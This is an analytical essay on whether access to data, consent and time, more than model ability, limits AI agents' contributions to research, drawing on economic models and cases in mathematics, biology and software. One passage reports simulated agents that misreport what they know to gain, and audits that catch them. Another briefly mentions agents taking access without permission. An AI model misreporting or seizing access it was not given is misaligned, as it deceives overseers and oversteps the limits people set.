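In a similar case in genetics, Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations, and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Michael Desai, a colleague of Schwartz's at Harvard, thought the question had limited scientific value and suggested looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. Gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, could account for about 95 percent of the departure from the standard model of ancestry in 5.7 billion such pairs from 113 Gambian genomes. Most classic analyses that rely on links between neighbouring variants leave out gene conversion.

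The first results were probably dull because Claude searched for questions that it had a method to answer. A question can stay open for twenty years because it is hard or because nobody has much need for the answer. Specialists know which reason applies, often without having written it down. Access to problems therefore involves both finding problems that can be solved and knowing which are worth solving, and Claude was much better at the first.

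The improvement between the two accounts doesn't show how much the choice of problems mattered, because Schwartz also had a newer model, a purpose-built toolkit and 19 collaborators. The forest and genetics projects are better evidence, because in each a specialist supplied a better question partway through and the results became more interesting, with no sign that a better model was responsible. But Schwartz picked these two successes for a post on Anthropic's website, and the specialists who judged the new questions more valuable were the ones who had proposed them.

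Later models may need less of this help, since a field's published papers contain many clues about what its researchers value. The physicists Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had a language model use a map of 58 million papers to generate research ideas tailored to particular scientists. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of the ideas and found about a quarter of them interesting. They might rate their colleagues' ideas no higher. Somebody would still have to separate the interesting ideas, more than a thousand of them, from the rest.

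### Changing the rules or changing the model

Schwartz's projects changed several things at once, but the experiments in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) vary the strength of a language model separately from the rules under which a group of models shares information. Han uses "institution" to mean the rules that determine who sees and reports what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record, and in what form the model making the decision receives that record.

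Write Y(rules, model) for a group's score on a task. The main comparison is the average of

Y(working rules, weaker model) − Y(no rules, stronger model).

A positive result means better rules helped more than a better model. Han also ran the same procedures with the useful part broken, for example with credentials that no longer identified the real experts. If the gain disappeared, it must have come from the information in the rules, not just the extra steps.

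The main tests used 50 versions of each task and two of Meta's Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the other with 70 billion.

| Task | Difficulty | What the rules did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered clues | No member of the group saw enough to find the answer | Gave each member different clues and pooled their reports | Small model with rules beat large model without by 58 percentage points |
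| Faulty evidence | Invalid reports entered the common pool | Checked every report before admitting it | 100% correct with rules, 0% without |
| False consensus | Several reports repeated the same wrong cue | Checked each claim against the original record | Small model with rules beat large model without by 68 percentage points |

The scattered-clues task is the closest to data access. It has twelve possible answers and sixteen cards that narrow them down. When three members saw two cards each, the group was right 26 percent of the time. With four cards each, accuracy rose to 96 percent. When four members divided all sixteen cards between them without overlap, it reached 100 percent. A stronger model can reason better, but only from the clues it receives.

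Han also simulated agents that could gain by misreporting what they knew. Auditing one report in ten raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 percent, and helped more than making the agents one step more capable. Penalties of any size made no difference if auditors could not recognise a false report. But when Han gave actual language models the chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions.

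Stronger models sometimes didn't need the rules because they could, for example, work out for themselves which record was the latest. Han tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on three tasks: keeping track of changing records, deciding which experts to trust, and dealing with strategic reports. The rules still helped DeepSeek a great deal, but they helped Gemini less and added nothing for Claude on any of the tasks.

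But in all three tasks, the model already had the raw information and only had to interpret it. This group of tests did not include the scattered clues. The results for Claude therefore show that ability can replace rules for handling information, but they don't show that it can replace information the model never received. Outside the laboratory, a better model may likewise need less help to interpret a hospital's untidy records and still be no closer to getting permission to read them.

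Han acknowledges that several of the tasks are artificial. The tests of the three stronger models used only ten versions of each task, and the "stronger" model in the table is far behind the best models of late 2026. Results on more natural questions were more mixed. For questions whose answers lie across several documents, using a hand-made map of links between documents retrieved 13.5 percentage points more of the necessary passages than an ordinary keyword search. A trained ranking model beat the map by another 7 points, but finding better passages did not clearly lead to better answers. Han could also hand out the cards at will, whereas outside an experiment the clues belong to people, who may refuse to share them.

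### Can a capable agent get the access it lacks?

Talented people often start without access too, and the most able go out and get it. A sufficiently capable agent might do the same by ordering tests from a commercial laboratory, controlling robots or generating its own data. It might also work through a company that exists to supply whatever it is missing. If so, today's access limits would reflect agents that aren't yet good enough to overcome them, and greater ability would remove them. (Agents that take access without permission are a separate matter.)

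Anthropic's work in biology is a good test of this argument. In April 2026 the company paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up building AI tools for planning drug development, according to R&D World. Anthropic has also run its own biology laboratory since the spring. In June it released an app that brings together the tools and software packages researchers use most, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026).

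By August, Claude had designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and had succeeded with 14, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Between 22 and 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical of such projects. Claude's skill didn't remove the need for a laboratory, but at those rates a laboratory has to test only about three to five designs for each success, instead of seven to ten.

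Ability therefore helps a model get access. Companies buy laboratories and build tools for a model because they expect it to use them well, much as a university admits a promising student. But people at Anthropic bought the equipment and signed the contracts, and human scientists do all the laboratory work, according to the company's announcement of the enzyme finding. The owner of an agent in this position decides what access it gets and for which problems.

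The enzyme finding also shows how much even a well-equipped project can lack. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and that a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already been studying them for four years. Someone with the right contacts might have learned of that work before the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the broader objection that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, when new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

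Consumer agents get access more easily. When an agent shops or sends email through its user's accounts, it uses the user's identity, payment card and legal standing, so the shop needs no special arrangement with the agent's maker. This kind of access could spread quickly because each user can agree to it separately. But the agent has only the access and money its user has, so it can't open records the user isn't allowed to see, and a thousand copies working for one person must share that person's bank balance.

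Agents can also generate data, though this works best where people already know the rules of the subject. Claude could produce its own evidence about a physicist's integral because a computer can calculate the integral to as many digits as anyone wants. But it relied on ecologists' counts to learn which trees had died on Barro Colorado Island, since no calculation could have told it.

Most of Schwartz's projects that needed data benefited from access that other people had already arranged. In economics, leading journals usually require authors to publish their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used this material to check 4,452 published studies, a project Schwartz worked on as a contractor for Anthropic. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices,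 and in 496 articles it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Its skill also removed one barrier, the cost of commercial software, by translating programs into free languages. But without the journals' rule, much of the data and code might never have been public.

### Barriers that need consent or time

A more capable agent or a larger budget can overcome some barriers, but others remain until somebody agrees or enough time passes. Many projects face both kinds.

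| What the agent lacks | What usually supplies it |
|---|---|
| A method known only in another field | Skill |
| Software that runs on available computers | Skill, sometimes money |
| A company's unwritten practices | Skill in asking, and employees willing to explain |
| A laboratory measurement | Money, and the time the experiment takes |
| Closed medical or business records | Consent from whoever controls them, sometimes also from the people they describe |
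| Authority to prescribe, sign or approve | Consent from an institution or a change in the law |
| Evidence about slow processes | Elapsed time |

Ability can make consent easier to get. A capable agent might write a more convincing application to use a hospital's records. It might also analyze them on the hospital's own computers, so that no patient's file has to leave. Money can help when a single owner is free to sell, but it helps much less when thousands of patients must each agree, or when the law forbids the holder to share the records at any price. In such cases the agent depends on other people's decisions, and running more copies of it doesn't increase the number of people willing to agree.

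The time research takes can also be partly reduced. A laboratory with more money can run a hundred independent experiments side by side, and a better model can reduce the number it needs, but neither speeds up a slow process. Ecologists have to return years later to measure how quickly the mix of trees in a forest changes, and a claim that a drug is safe for five years takes five years to test directly. If a regulator is willing to accept a prediction instead, the obstacle is getting the regulator's agreement rather than waiting five years.

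A surgeon usually earns trust through a licence and a long record, but an AI model may not have time to build such a record, because the company using it may replace it within months. Running many copies of the model helps when results come quickly, because a thousand agents can build up a long record in a few days. It helps much less when results take years, because the model being tested is likely to be obsolete by then.

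More capable agents can make consent harder to get. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, reports that monthly submissions had risen from about 9,900 in September 2016 to about 40,400 in September 2026, and that arXiv cited growth driven by AI. One person with 36 manuscripts like those from Schwartz's project would now need eighteen months to post them all, and a faster agent would only add to the backlog. A team of twenty could post the 36 manuscripts in one month.

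## How much does extra intelligence help when other steps stay slow?

arXiv's limit of two papers a month is an unusually rigid bottleneck, since neither money nor a better model lets one person post a third. Most slow steps in research give way a little. A laboratory can run more experiments if it hires more people, and cheaper analysis frees money to hire them. How much faster research goes when some steps become nearly free depends on what the other steps cost, and on how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another.

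In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to calculate how much extra intelligence helps when other steps stay slow. He takes the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested studying how much being smarter helps with a given task.

### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data, building a prototype and testing it. People can do any of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" here means telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and machine productivity is how much they get done at those tasks. Leaving out some constants, the model says that

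progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ),

where r is the output of each task and θ is the substitution parameter, which sets how far plenty at one task makes up for scarcity at another.

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which is found by dividing 1 by each output, averaging the results, and dividing 1 by that average. If two tasks have outputs of 1 and 100, their ordinary average is 50.5 and their harmonic average is 1.98. Raising the stronger output from 100 to 1,000 increases the harmonic average by less than 1 percent, while raising the weaker one from 1 to 2 almost doubles it. The weakest task dominates because raising outputs to a negative power makes the smallest output the largest term in the total.

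Jones assumes that θ is negative. In the San Francisco Fed talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he imagined making cancer researchers infinitely productive at half of their tasks while their productivity at the other half stayed at 1. Their overall productivity would be the harmonic average of one and infinity, which is two.

### The most that perfect machines can add

That example ignores money. Suppose a laboratory has $9 million a year for two tasks that matter equally. Machines do the analysis for $1 million a unit, and people do the experiments for $4 million a unit. With θ at −1, and again leaving out a constant,

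progress = 1 ÷ (1/analysis + 1/experiments).

The best plan is to spend $3 million on analysis and $6 million on experiments. That buys 3 units of analysis and 1.5 of experiments, so progress is 1 ÷ (1/3 + 2/3) = 1. An equal split would give progress of 0.9.

If the machines become infinitely productive, analysis is free and its term drops to zero. With the same 1.5 units of experiments, progress rises to 1.5. The laboratory can also put the $3 million it saves into more experiments, which raises progress to 2.25. The whole budget then goes to experiments, and better machines can't raise progress any further.

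The same reasoning covers any number of tasks and any negative θ. If a unit of some task costs c, the best plan gives that task a share of the budget proportional to c^b, where b = θ/(θ − 1). Progress is then proportional to the budget times S^(−1/b), where S is the sum of c^b over all tasks. Machine tasks make up the same share of S as they do of spending, so call that share s. When machines become infinitely productive, their costs vanish, only 1 − s of the sum remains, and progress rises by a factor of

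(1 − s)^(−1/b).

At θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2. Jones sets s at one-third, because labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. The limit is then (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, as in the example. But much of the other third is spent on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, perfect AI removes one-sixth of the sum instead of one-third, and the limit falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

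Both figures are upper limits. Making machines 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by s percent, which here is a third of 1 percent. Each further 1 percent helps less, because spending shifts away from the tasks machines do as they improve.

### Reach and skill

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If people keep only a fraction ρ of their current tasks and machines are infinitely productive at the rest, the limit becomes (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b). The table uses Jones's full formula, with θ = −1, one-third of spending on machines, and machines initially doing half of all tasks. Each entry is the factor by which progress speeds up.

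| Machine productivity | No human tasks taken over | 25% taken over | 50% taken over | 90% taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 59 |
| Infinite | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 225 |

Once machines are very good at the tasks they do, giving them more tasks raises the multiple far more than making them better at the ones they have. If machines are already 100 times as productive as today's, making them infinitely productive adds about 0.2 to the multiple. Having them take over a quarter of the human tasks adds 1.4, and having them take over 90 percent adds 57.

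However, using machines for more tasks achieves little if they don't also become more capable. If machines no better than today's took over 90 percent of human tasks, the rate of progress would only double. Jones points out that using a machine barely worth adopting for more tasks brings no gain, because it costs about as much as the people it replaces.

Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. With these numbers, AI can't reach that threshold, however capable it is, until it has taken over about half of human research tasks. In Jones's model, even millions of AIs in what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would fall short if more than half of the human tasks had to happen outside a computer.

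### Where access enters

People have to do any task that an agent can't access, however capable the agent is. Agents that are 100 times as productive as today's machines and can do 90 percent of human research tasks would speed up research 59 times if they had access to all of those tasks. If closed records, missing permissions and a lack of equipment confined them to 25 percent, they would speed it up 3.4 times. Even infinitely productive agents would speed it up only 4 times under the same restrictions, so wider access would help far more than a better model.

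Jones's description of an economics project using US administrative data shows how many steps can depend on access. Researchers have to think of a question and a method, get approval from the Census Bureau, work at a secure data centre, learn how the database is organised, write the code and pass a disclosure review. An agent that writes perfect code speeds up only the coding. The Census Bureau still has to approve the project before the agent can read the data, and the data centre has to let the agent run there.

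Users of Jones's model can choose a narrow or a broad goal, and that choice determines whether the model includes institutional uptake. If the goal is a finished paper, the model leaves out what officials do with it. Persuading officials becomes another task if the goal is a better tax policy, and people will probably keep that task. Broader goals usually include more tasks that AI can't take over.

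Poor access can also make a task expensive for an agent without making it impossible. In the model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. If a specialist has to check every result, the task may stay with people even though an agent could do it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, separates the two effects. It assumes that AI could technically take over 60 percent of tasks, but that the costs of checking, liability and integration limit it to 80 percent of those, or 48 percent of all tasks. These fractions are for a whole economy. If they applied to the human research tasks in Jones's example, the limit with infinite productivity would fall from 14 to about 8.

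Jones's model probably understates some access limits, because it assumes that people can do any work machines can't and that money can always buy more of that work. Records closed to an agent may also be closed to its human colleagues. If the scarce step needs consent or time, the laboratory can't use its savings to buy more of it, and the gain in the $9 million example stays closer to 1.5 than 2.25.

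### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results depend heavily on θ. If θ is −1/2, bottlenecks are weaker, and the limits of 2.25 and 225 rise to 3.4 and 3,375. If θ is −2, they fall to 1.8 and 58. If θ is zero or above, infinite productivity at some tasks makes progress infinite.

Jones's choice of −1 comes mainly from research he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on teams of scientists and inventors. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), the impact of a team's work is typically near the harmonic average of its members' records, and the less-cited members predict it better than the more-cited ones. If a strong member could fully make up for a weak one, the impact would follow the ordinary average instead. According to Jones, θ appears to be negative in all of the hundreds of fields studied, with a median of about −1. But this research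 compared people with other people, so it doesn't show how well brilliant analysis makes up for a shortage of experiments or a slow ethics committee.

Jones also argues from experience with computers. Statistical software does in a minute what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up to match. Over five decades, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, has roughly tripled. Strong bottlenecks would explain both facts, but so would problems getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which Jones's model represents with a separate parameter. Software may have helped economists enormously, but only enough to keep up with harder questions.

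Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, combine the tasks differently. They split research into four stages (generating questions, ideas and designs, then testing them) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. A tenfold improvement at any stage makes research as a whole ten times as productive, and there is no ceiling, although a stage that fails completely still stops everything. They still think experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time.

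Direct measurements could show which formula is more accurate, but few exist. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between computing power and researchers. It found the two highly interchangeable under one specification and not interchangeable at all under another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds almost no evidence on how research output responds to AI capability, partly because studies of AI's usefulness don't report capability in a usable form.

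Jones proposes using AI benchmarks to measure how the quality of individual tasks affects the whole project. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately marked tasks. Researchers could vary the quality of work on some of those tasks and measure the effect on the whole replication. Benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, which assumes θ = 1. That assumption suits an exam, but not a rocket that fails if one part in fifty is faulty. Jones has since been a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research.

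### What the model holds fixed

Jones treats the list of tasks as given, but new tools create new work. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who wrote a discussion of his paper, observes that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high. If AI has the same effect, the automated share of tasks will grow more slowly than we would expect from counting today's tasks. For instance, a laboratory that receives a thousand AI-generated hypotheses needs someone to rank them, a job that hardly existed when it had ten.

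The model also holds wages, machine prices and the research budget constant. Jones defends this as a starting point because research and development is only about 3 percent of the economy. The assumption is harmless for a single laboratory. But if every laboratory spent its savings on experiments, skilled experimenters would cost more, and each laboratory would get less than the extra 0.75 of a unit in the example. However, research that yields more per dollar may attract bigger budgets, and in the model doubling the budget doubles progress.

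All of these multiples describe an initial jump. Jones cites evidence from the whole economy and from computer chips that exponential progress gets harder to sustain as a field advances, so a burst of AI capability probably speeds up progress more at first than later.

Slow-improving industries also limit how much discoveries speed up economic growth. Cheaper solar cells do little to lower the cost of a haircut, and industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. This reduces the acceleration a second time, after slow steps have already reduced it within each field of research. A smaller acceleration could still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if annual productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

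### Weak links across an economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to a whole economy, whose bottlenecks they call weak links. They measure substitution with σ, which equals 1/(1 − θ), so Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. They use a σ of 0.3, which means stronger bottlenecks.

There are two kinds of evidence for a low σ. First, most estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers fall below 1, and the average in one review is 0.3. Those estimates include the effect of moving tasks from workers to machines, so σ for a fixed division of tasks should be even lower. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily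 replace other inputs, we would expect businesses to spend a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise US output by about 2 percent if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 percent at 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5. For the same share and a σ of 0.5, Benjamin Jones's formula gives 125 percent, because it includes the gain from moving the freed resources to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as in the example of the laboratory that reached 1.5 by running the same experiments as before. This in effect leaves the replaced office workers idle, so their estimates are too low for any period long enough for those workers to find other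 work.

Their history of automation supports the lesson about reach. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. This figure is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines improved barely faster than people did, and the result largely disappears.

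In their forecasts, AI helps produce ideas, which lead to more automation and then to more ideas. If machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and, in the model, incomes become infinite before 2060. Infinite incomes require machines to take over every essential task. If people always do 5 percent of tasks, infinite productivity in the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions.

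In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and also make its dangers arrive sooner, because faster growth requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker has to break only one.

### Can people reorganise the work around scarce steps?

Critics think these models underestimate people's incentive to get round bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would direct it at the tasks holding them back. AI agents might also relieve the shortage of labour directly by acting as extra workers. At some bottlenecks, people and AI might work on the same task, so better AI would make people faster too.

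Other models include some of these effects. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks depend on one another, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that better AI technology shrinks the share of AI research that only people can do. Skill and reach then grow together, so moving down a column of Jones's table also means moving right. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects that by 2040 growth will be at least 30 percent, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Charles Jones presented, mostly because they expect automation to come sooner.

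The critics are right that ability is most valuable when it saves on the scarce step. Suppose that, in the laboratory with free analysis, better designs cut the cost of each unit of experiments from $4 million to $2 million. Progress then doubles from 2.25 to 4.5, which no improvement in analysis alone could achieve. Claude's protein designs had a similar effect because more of them worked, so laboratories had fewer to test. But even if every design worked, someone would have to make and test one protein for each success.

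Early evidence shows that testing hypotheses and checking AI's output are becoming the next bottleneck in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output. Jones's model predicts this pattern when some tasks speed up and others don't, but the survey covers scientists' first years with these tools, before most laboratories have had time to reorganise.

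People have long had strong reasons to work around slow steps, and the falling income share of computers reflects whatever reorganisation people managed. This is good evidence about computers that followed instructions, but weaker evidence about agents that can redesign the work themselves. Coey's point that AI may change the model's parameters applies most strongly here. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues expect large gains to require new scientific workflows and training, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, so even a successful reorganisation would take time.

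When a step requires someone's approval, such as the Census Bureau's, researchers usually get around it by doing a different project. Economists who can't get the administrative records can use public data and finish much sooner, but they can then study only the questions that public data can answer.

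## What happens where problems are public and answers can be checked by computer?

Mathematicians seldom need a permit, a laboratory or a closed archive. Their open problems and most of their literature are public, and so is much of the world's software. In Jones's model, AI should speed up purely cognitive work like this the most, because nearly every step can be done on a computer. If access is the main limit on AI agents elsewhere, mathematics, theoretical computer science and software should give some idea of what agents can do without that limit.

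Computers can also check many of the answers. To check proofs, mathematicians mainly use Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013. They write out every step as code, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces the need to check an argument repeatedly by hand. Programmers rely more on test suites, which run a program on many inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

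Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts, and people had expected the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. In 2026, Claude translated it into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other open problems

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper in English. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the right statement. Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to that statement.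 Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

Alpöge also contributed to the mathematics by combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steering Claude towards a similar situation for the prime numbers. After that, Alpöge said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Alpöge and Claude therefore had access to a competitor's published work.

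Because a single famous proof could be a fluke, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked what had happened to each. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was not mainly disproving conjectures.

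Ranking problems by how often papers mention them has the advantage that no AI company chose the list. But papers may mention a problem often because it is old or easy to state, so the ranking is only a rough guide to importance. The recent wave also includes results by people who relied heavily on AI, and dividing the credit can be hard. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a benchmark of 50 open problems, counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It refused to count one solution because an author said separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible.

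Neither count includes failed attempts, but a success rate can be estimated for OpenAI's October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63 percent of these results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

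The other problems were just as public, so the model probably failed to solve them because they were too hard for it at that level of effort, not because it lacked access.

Ability also explains most of the change over time. The Riemann hypothesis was just as public in 2024, when models could already read nearly all the mathematics that the models of 2026 could. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Better models with roughly the same access achieved far more, so by the test for telling access from ability, ability was the tighter limit in mathematics up to 2026. The later models did have somewhat more access, because they had larger computing budgets and could build on one another's results.

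### An algorithm that researchers had nearly found

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and standard methods take about n³ steps. Many computer scientists believed that nobody could lower either exponent, partly because lots of people had tried and failed, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

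In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Claude model had found the underlying algorithm in a session without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and made it readable.

The practical gain is tiny. Even for a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, before counting any extra overhead in the new method. The theoretical effect is much larger because researchers had spent years proving that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. They usually did so to argue that a problem was hard, but the same proofs can turn one new algorithm into many. Claude's algorithm therefore refuted several other hypotheses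 as well.

Researchers had also come close to the algorithm. Vassilevska Williams and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach with different algebraic building blocks, and Akmal wrote up their unsuccessful attempts in 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models those unpublished notes, a 1982 paper containing the right building block, and a paper stating some related conjectures. Claude Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 27. After one more prompt, each model found an algorithm that, combined with known results, refutes the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses.

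Vassilevska Williams then took away the notes and left the two papers. Neither model refuted the conjectures in three attempts.

This case is close to a direct comparison of access with ability, and either was enough. The public models succeeded once they had the notes, and a stronger model succeeded without human input. The evidence is thin because Vassilevska Williams ran the successful version only once on each model and already knew which old paper to attach. But it suggests that some valuable data is in researchers' abandoned drafts, even in mathematics, where so much is public.

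Published ideas can also go unused because no one connects them with the right problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer found it, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was available to everyone, so the model's advantage was in connecting it with these problems.

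### Rewriting and verifying software

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches some memory errors before a program runs. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian account, reports that the translation covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

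Sumner designed and supervised the process, in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. People had also supplied an unusually complete description of the goal, because the old program defined what the new one should do and its existing tests could check the match. The new version passed all of those tests on six platforms before the team merged it into the main code. Sumner disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and that much of the work used a then-unreleased version of Claude.

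Getting the new version to users took longer. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release. In the previous 18 days, the backlog of changes proposed by Bun's coding bot and awaiting a decision had grown from 1,277 to 2,475. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists promised release dates from 7 July onwards, and on 17 August Sumner was still promising the release for the next day.

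The critics don't establish why the release slipped, so the delay doesn't show that human review had become the bottleneck. The team was adding many other fixes, and it had found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced despite the tests. Some people were already using the new code, because Anthropic had built it into its programming tool, Claude Code. At most, the episode shows that translating a program is only one part of delivering it, and that the 11 days cover only the translation.

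A proof offers a stronger guarantee than tests because it can cover every input of a given kind. Anthropic's October 2026 post *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

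These guarantees cover specific properties, not the safety of the software as a whole. For one library, which supports a type of computer chip, Claude proved that test programs running one task at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Other kinds of flaws could remain. Human effort therefore shifts from writing the proof to deciding which properties are worth proving.

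### The limits that remain

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that within five days of Alpöge's announcement, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000. All the computer checks passed again. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The second version ran to 265 pages and reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but did not prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true but cannot yet follow why.

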